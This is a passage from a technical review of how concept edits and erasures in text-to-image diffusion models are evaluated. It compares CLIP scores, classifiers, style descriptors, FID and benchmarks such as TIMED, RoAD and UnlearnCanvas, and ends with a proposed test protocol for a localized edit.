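When an edit replaces old content with new, Arad and colleagues use CLIP to decide which of two texts a picture $x$ matches better. For a set $P$ of pictures from related prompts and a set $N$ from unrelated ones,

$$\text{generalization} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{CLIP}(x, \text{new}) > \mathrm{CLIP}(x, \text{old})\big],$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{CLIP}(x, \text{old}) > \mathrm{CLIP}(x, \text{new})\big].$$

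If the edit makes dogs green, $P$ might contain pictures of puppies, with "a green puppy" as the new text and "a puppy" as the old one. $N$ might contain pictures of cats, with "a green cat" and "a cat".

Removing a style needs a wider range of measures:

| Prompt | Score | Desired result | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a house in the style of Van Gogh" | efficacy | a house without his style | style descriptor, and a question about the house |
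| "a house in the style of a Dutch artist with one ear" | generalization | the same | the same |
| "The Starry Night" | generalization | no swirls | style descriptor, human judges |
| "a house in the style of Monet" | specificity | still a Monet | style descriptor or classifier |
| "a photo of a landscape" | specificity | no change | comparison with the unedited model's picture from the same noise |
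| thousands of ordinary captions | specificity | no loss of quality | FID or KID |

An editor who wants to prevent imitations but keep the famous painting would count "The Starry Night" under specificity instead.

After using DiffQuickFix to remove Van Gogh's style, Basu and colleagues tested the edited model with descriptions such as "tormented Dutch artist" and the misspelling "van gog". The edit worked for most of these prompts, but not for a painting's title. However, a paraphrase tests generalization only if the unedited model produces Van Gogh's style in response to it, because otherwise the edit has nothing to remove.

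### How the measures mislead

A low CLIP score can mean that the edit removed the style or that it ruined the picture. Comparing the picture's scores for two texts is safer, because poor quality should lower both. But one text will still score higher when the picture resembles neither. The specificity formula also tests only for the new attribute, so a cat that has turned into a brown dog would count as unchanged if its CLIP score were higher for "a cat" than for "a green cat".

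Classifiers work well for objects, but a removal score based on them can count a ruined picture as a success. *UnlearnCanvas* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) counted a removal as successful whenever its classifier no longer recognized the target. After an object was removed with ESD, which fine-tunes a model to steer away from a concept, the classifier mostly labelled the pictures "sea" or "trees". These pictures contained no clear object and only looked like waves or foliage.

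Classifiers are less reliable for real painting styles. The researchers fine-tuned one on WikiArt, a collection of real artworks. It identified the style of 85.4 per cent of its test paintings, but only 56.7 per cent of images generated by a version of Stable Diffusion 2.0 fine-tuned on the same collection.

Style descriptors are vectors from a network trained to compare artistic styles. They are better suited than CLIP to measuring brushwork, but their scores have no obvious cut-off. In PixArt-α, images in the styles of various artists had an average style score of 0.848. When Zarei and colleagues withheld the artist's name from the best six neighbouring blocks, the average fell only to 0.767. However, they used CLIP to score their removal of 30 artists.

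Visual question answering can check for almost any concept, including an object that the edit should have spared. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, showed a vision-language model three examples of a concept before asking whether a new picture contained it. The model was 82.5 per cent accurate for styles and 83.2 per cent for fictional characters. A different vision-language model was 76.1 per cent accurate for styles. They argue that the scores still capture meaningful differences between editing methods. That is reasonable for large differences, but such a model probably makes most of its mistakes on half-removed styles.

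FID compares two sets of pictures, and as with KID, lower scores are better. It can detect general damage but easily misses the loss of one painter's style, because ordinary captions rarely mention painters. When Orgad and colleagues tested TIME, FID improved from 12.67 to 12.10 even though specificity fell from 90 to 68 per cent.

FID is more informative when it compares an edited model's pictures with the unedited model's instead of with real photographs. Moon and colleagues calculated both versions. MACE had a better average score than UCE against real photographs (13.3 versus 13.8) but a worse one against the unedited model's pictures (4.6 versus 3.4), so MACE had changed ordinary pictures more without making them less like photographs.

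People can distinguish a missing style from a spoiled picture if the researcher asks about both, but they are too slow for the largest tests. Moon and colleagues' benchmark has 10,000 main prompts for each of 33 concepts, so rating one picture per prompt for seven methods would mean looking at about 2.3 million pictures. People are more useful for checking the automatic measures on a sample.

### TIMED and RoAD

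Orgad and colleagues built TIMED to test edits to a model's default assumptions. It has 147 edits, each with five related prompts that the edit should affect and five that it should not. For the edit that turns dogs green, the first group includes "a puppy" and "a chihuahua", and the second includes "a wolf" and "a fox". The researchers first asked the unedited model for each new attribute explicitly. They dropped 43 edits for which fewer than 80 per cent of the pictures showed the attribute, since an edit can't make a model draw what it couldn't draw before.

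RoAD, from Arad and colleagues, has 100 edits that change either who holds a role, such as Prince of Wales, or how something looks. Each edit has five prompts to test generalization and five to test specificity. In the published example of a role edit, the specificity prompts use close neighbours, including Prince Harry and the Duchess of Cambridge. The generalization test looks easier than TIMED's, because four of the five prompts in that example repeat the words "The Prince of Wales".

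Arad and colleagues ran TIME and ReFACT on both sets:

| Test set | Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMED | unedited | 4.3% | 6.2% | 95.7% | 12.67 |
| TIMED | TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% | 12.10 |
| TIMED | ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% | 12.48 |
| RoAD | unedited | 1.2% | 3.8% | 99.4% | 12.67 |
| RoAD | TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% | 17.56 |
| RoAD | ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% | 12.47 |

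TIME's specificity on TIMED is almost eight points higher here than in Orgad and colleagues' test, probably because Arad and colleagues used a larger CLIP model as the judge. The unedited model's specificity is also higher, at 95.7 per cent compared with 90.1, so the loss from editing is similar: 20 points here and 22 in the earlier test. Researchers should report this loss alongside the raw score, since some of the apparent damage in the raw score comes from the judge's mistakes.

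Both teams also tried fine-tuning. Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder to produce the keys and values that TIME uses as targets. With the best setting, generalization was 57.9 per cent and specificity 47.4, compared with 67.8 and 65.4 for TIME. The figures for TIME match its validation scores, so this test probably covered only eight edits. The team also used a learning rate of 0.01, which is very high for a pretrained network.

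Arad and colleagues used a rate 200 times lower and trained only the matrix that ReFACT edits, but fine-tuning still changed more than they intended. After they changed the Tower of Pisa into the Eiffel Tower, the prompt "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa" produced a tower without a couple, and the Colosseum also became an Eiffel Tower. Both closed-form methods therefore beat simple fine-tuning, but neither experiment included a fine-tuning method designed to protect other concepts.

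### Closed-form edits against fine-tuning on removal benchmarks

UnlearnCanvas makes styles easier to measure by using artificial ones. Zhang and colleagues took 20 photographs of each of 20 objects and used a commercial photo editor to render each photograph in 60 styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results, and a classifier identified the style of the fine-tuned model's pictures with 98 per cent accuracy. Every picture has both a style and an object label, so the benchmark can be used to test whether removing a style makes a model worse at drawing objects, and vice versa.

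The table shows four of the nine methods tested. "Removed" is the percentage of pictures in which the classifier no longer recognized the target. The other percentages are the classifier's accuracy on concepts that the edit should have left intact.

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
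| UCE (closed form) | 98.4 | 60.2 | 47.7 | 94.3 | 39.4 | 34.7 | 182 |
| ESD (fine-tuning) | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 | 66 |
| SalUn (fine-tuning of selected weights) | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 | 61 |
| Concept Ablation (fine-tuning) | 60.8 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 46.7 | 90.1 | 82.0 | 54 |

UCE and ESD seem to remove styles equally well, but they differ in what else they remove. SalUn best balances removing the target concept with preserving everything else. It uses gradients to choose which weights to train, so this result is encouraging for localized editing. However, SalUn also replaces the removed concept with a random other one, so its success may not come from the choice of weights.

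The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark gives very different results for UCE. Moon and colleagues chose 33 concepts that a company might have to remove: ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten protected characters such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of unsafe content. They used a language model to write about 10,000 varied prompts for each concept. To test specificity, they took the 100 dictionary words closest to each concept according to CLIP and generated ten pictures per word. They also used a vision-language model to check whether everything else in the prompt still appeared. The table gives averages for the ten styles in Stable Diffusion 1.5, mostly as percentages.

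| Method | Pictures with the removed style | Neighbouring words still drawn | Rest of the prompt drawn | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.8 | 69.8 | 57.0 | 13.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 41.3 | 67.6 | 60.2 | 13.3 |
| UCE | 36.3 | 69.6 | 60.1 | 13.6 |
| MACE | 19.6 | 46.9 | 56.0 | 13.1 |
| ESD | 9.8 | 38.4 | 55.6 | 14.4 |
| Receler (trains an add-on) | 3.8 | 33.7 | 50.6 | 14.7 |

Among these five methods, those that removed more of the style also did more damage to neighbouring concepts, with one small exception. UCE did little damage to neighbouring concepts but left the style in more than a third of the pictures. For celebrities, however, it reduced recognition from 62.8 to 0.1 per cent. This may be because a small change to a face can make a person unrecognizable, while Van Gogh's style can still be recognizable when weakened.

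Part of the disagreement about UCE may come from how strongly each team applied it. In UnlearnCanvas, it removed nearly everything and did great damage, while on the styles in Moon and colleagues' benchmark it removed much less and did much less damage. UCE also took 434 seconds in one study and about 6 seconds in the other on the same type of graphics processor, which suggests different settings. Strength can't be the whole explanation, because in the comparison with CAD, UCE removed objects almost completely and hardly affected other classes. The fine-tuning on UnlearnCanvas could also matter, since it taught the model dozens of styles through one sentence pattern, which may have given the styles similar text vectors.

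*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) puts twelve methods and nine measures into one software library, which should make such conflicts easier to resolve. Its public leaderboard compares the methods only on removing nudity, so it doesn't yet settle the question for styles.

### Close, broad and narrow neighbours

Basu and colleagues checked DiffQuickFix for side effects using ten concepts: Van Gogh, Monet, Dalí, Greg Rutkowski, Jeremy Mann, R2-D2, Nemo, Snoopy, "cat" and "grumpy cat". CLIP scores for the nine concepts they left in place were nearly unchanged, but this is weak evidence that the method avoids side effects, because most of the concepts are unrelated and removing Van Gogh, for example, would be unlikely to harm R2-D2.

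Averaging could also hide damage to a single neighbour. Removing 50 artists at once lowered the score for their names by 0.08. If removing Van Gogh had lowered Monet's score by that much and left the other eight scores unchanged, the average over the nine concepts would have fallen by less than 0.01.

Removing "grumpy cat", an internet celebrity, should leave ordinary cats alone, but removing "cat" should remove the grumpy one too. If removing "cat" left the score for "grumpy cat" unchanged, the edit would have failed to generalize, but this test would count the result as good specificity.

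Later studies found that edits do most of their damage to closely related concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that after various methods removed "cup", recognition of cups fell below 10 per cent, as intended, but recognition of wine glasses also fell, from over 90 per cent to under 50 in every edited model.

An edit can also affect visual neighbours of its target. Moon and colleagues removed Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, and then asked for a banana. The unedited model drew a banana in eight of ten pictures, compared with two after ESD and six after UCE. MACE sometimes gave bananas the wrong colour. With ten pictures per word, the drop after UCE could be chance, but the drop after ESD is hard to attribute to chance.

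Erasing a concept can also harm concepts that are not closely related to it. In *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025), removing "English Springer", a breed of dog, harmed closely related concepts and left most others intact, but it also harmed "bell cote" and "oboe". The unedited model had drawn these two correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for other concepts. A test of specificity should therefore include concepts the model barely manages to draw. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) tested 13 concepts, using the other 12 as controls each time, and shows that removing Van Gogh can also harm Picasso and even "church".

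Narrow removals are especially difficult. Zhang and colleagues tried to remove combinations such as dogs in Van Gogh's style, while keeping other objects in that style and dogs in other styles. ESD removed the combination in 91.4 per cent of pictures, but accuracy fell to 4.9 per cent for other objects in the same style and to 14.7 per cent for the same object in other styles. SalUn kept these accuracies at 62.5 and 70.9 per cent respectively, but removed the combination in only 42.2 per cent of pictures.

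For Van Gogh, closer neighbours would include the broader prompt "an oil painting", painters such as Gauguin and Cézanne, and subjects he often painted, such as sunflowers and cypresses. A closed-form edit should also be tested on neighbours chosen by their text vectors, because it moves every input in proportion to its overlap with the edited one, as the two-dimensional example showed. Editing Van Gogh might therefore affect Jan van Eyck more than Gauguin. An editor can calculate the overlap for thousands of names without generating any images, then test the names with the most overlap.

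### More edits, more damage

Small side effects can accumulate across edits. After 82 simultaneous edits at a $\lambda$ of 1,000, TIME had low specificity but a generalization of 75 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for single edits at the same $\lambda$. Although the test sets differ, the pattern suggests that the edits reinforced each other, improving results on related prompts while worsening them on unrelated ones.

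Edits can also work against each other. Orgad and colleagues used TIME to balance the numbers of men and women in pictures of 35 professions. They measured the imbalance on a scale from 0 (equal numbers) to 1 (only one gender). Editing each profession in a fresh copy of the model lowered the average imbalance from 0.57 to 0.28, but editing all 35 in the same model lowered it only to 0.48.

Making edits in sequence can cause a sudden drop in accuracy on concepts the model should have kept. When Zhang and colleagues removed six styles one after another, UCE's accuracy on everything it should have kept fell from 81.4 to 29.4 per cent at the second removal. With several methods, styles removed earlier also began to reappear. A concept may therefore remain in a model even when it is absent from the model's ordinary outputs.

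ReFACT performed much better over its 90 successive edits. DiffQuickFix removed the styles of 50 artists, but the published score for that edit covers only those 50. A test on 50 other artists would show how much the edit changed styles it was meant to spare.

### Comparing edits of equal strength

A weak edit does little damage, so averaging all the scores can favor a method that changes too little. Moon and colleagues ranked seven methods on nine measures. UCE had the best average rank, although it ranked sixth at removing the target. An unedited model would also do well on most of the preservation measures.

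The problem also affects the comparison between localized and full fine-tuning. Zarei and colleagues trained five blocks in one version and all 28 in the other, for the same number of steps, but CLIP scores are the only evidence that both removed the artists equally well. Training only five blocks might have left more of the brushwork behind, which the researchers could check by applying style descriptors to their existing images.

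Their localization tests also nearly provide a control for the choice of blocks. They withheld artists' names from each window of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt-α in turn. The best window lowered the style score by 0.081, and the six blocks chosen by their ranking lowered it by 0.070. They compared the ranking only with the best window. The average over all 28 windows would show how much better the ranking is than an arbitrary choice.

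### A protocol for a localized edit

The following test would show whether LocoEdit benefits from its located layers when it removes Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

1. Write the test prompts before editing, and keep them separate from those used to locate the layers or tune the edit. For efficacy and generalization, keep only prompts for which the unedited model draws a recognizable Van Gogh.
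2. For specificity, include painters with similar styles, names with similar text vectors, his usual subjects, broader prompts such as "an oil painting", and a few things the model draws poorly.
3. Apply the same edit to layers 8 and 9, to randomly chosen pairs of layers, and to all 16 cross-attention layers. With only 14 other neighbouring pairs, it is also possible to test every one.
4. Vary $\lambda$ for each version and compare specificity at equal efficacy. If random pairs do as well as layers 8 and 9, the benefit comes from editing few layers, not from finding the right ones. If a pair never removes the style, report the most it achieves.
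5. Use the same starting noise for every version and at least 1,000 pictures per group. With scores around 70 per cent, a difference of five points between two independent groups of that size is about 2.4 standard errors.
6. Measure style with a style descriptor, the rest of the prompt with visual question answering, and general quality with FID against the unedited model. Have people rate a sample without knowing which version made each picture, and ask them separately whether the style is gone and whether the picture is intact.
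7. Repeat the test for at least 30 painters, first one at a time and then with 10 and 30 removals in the same model. Report the worst-affected neighbour as well as the average.
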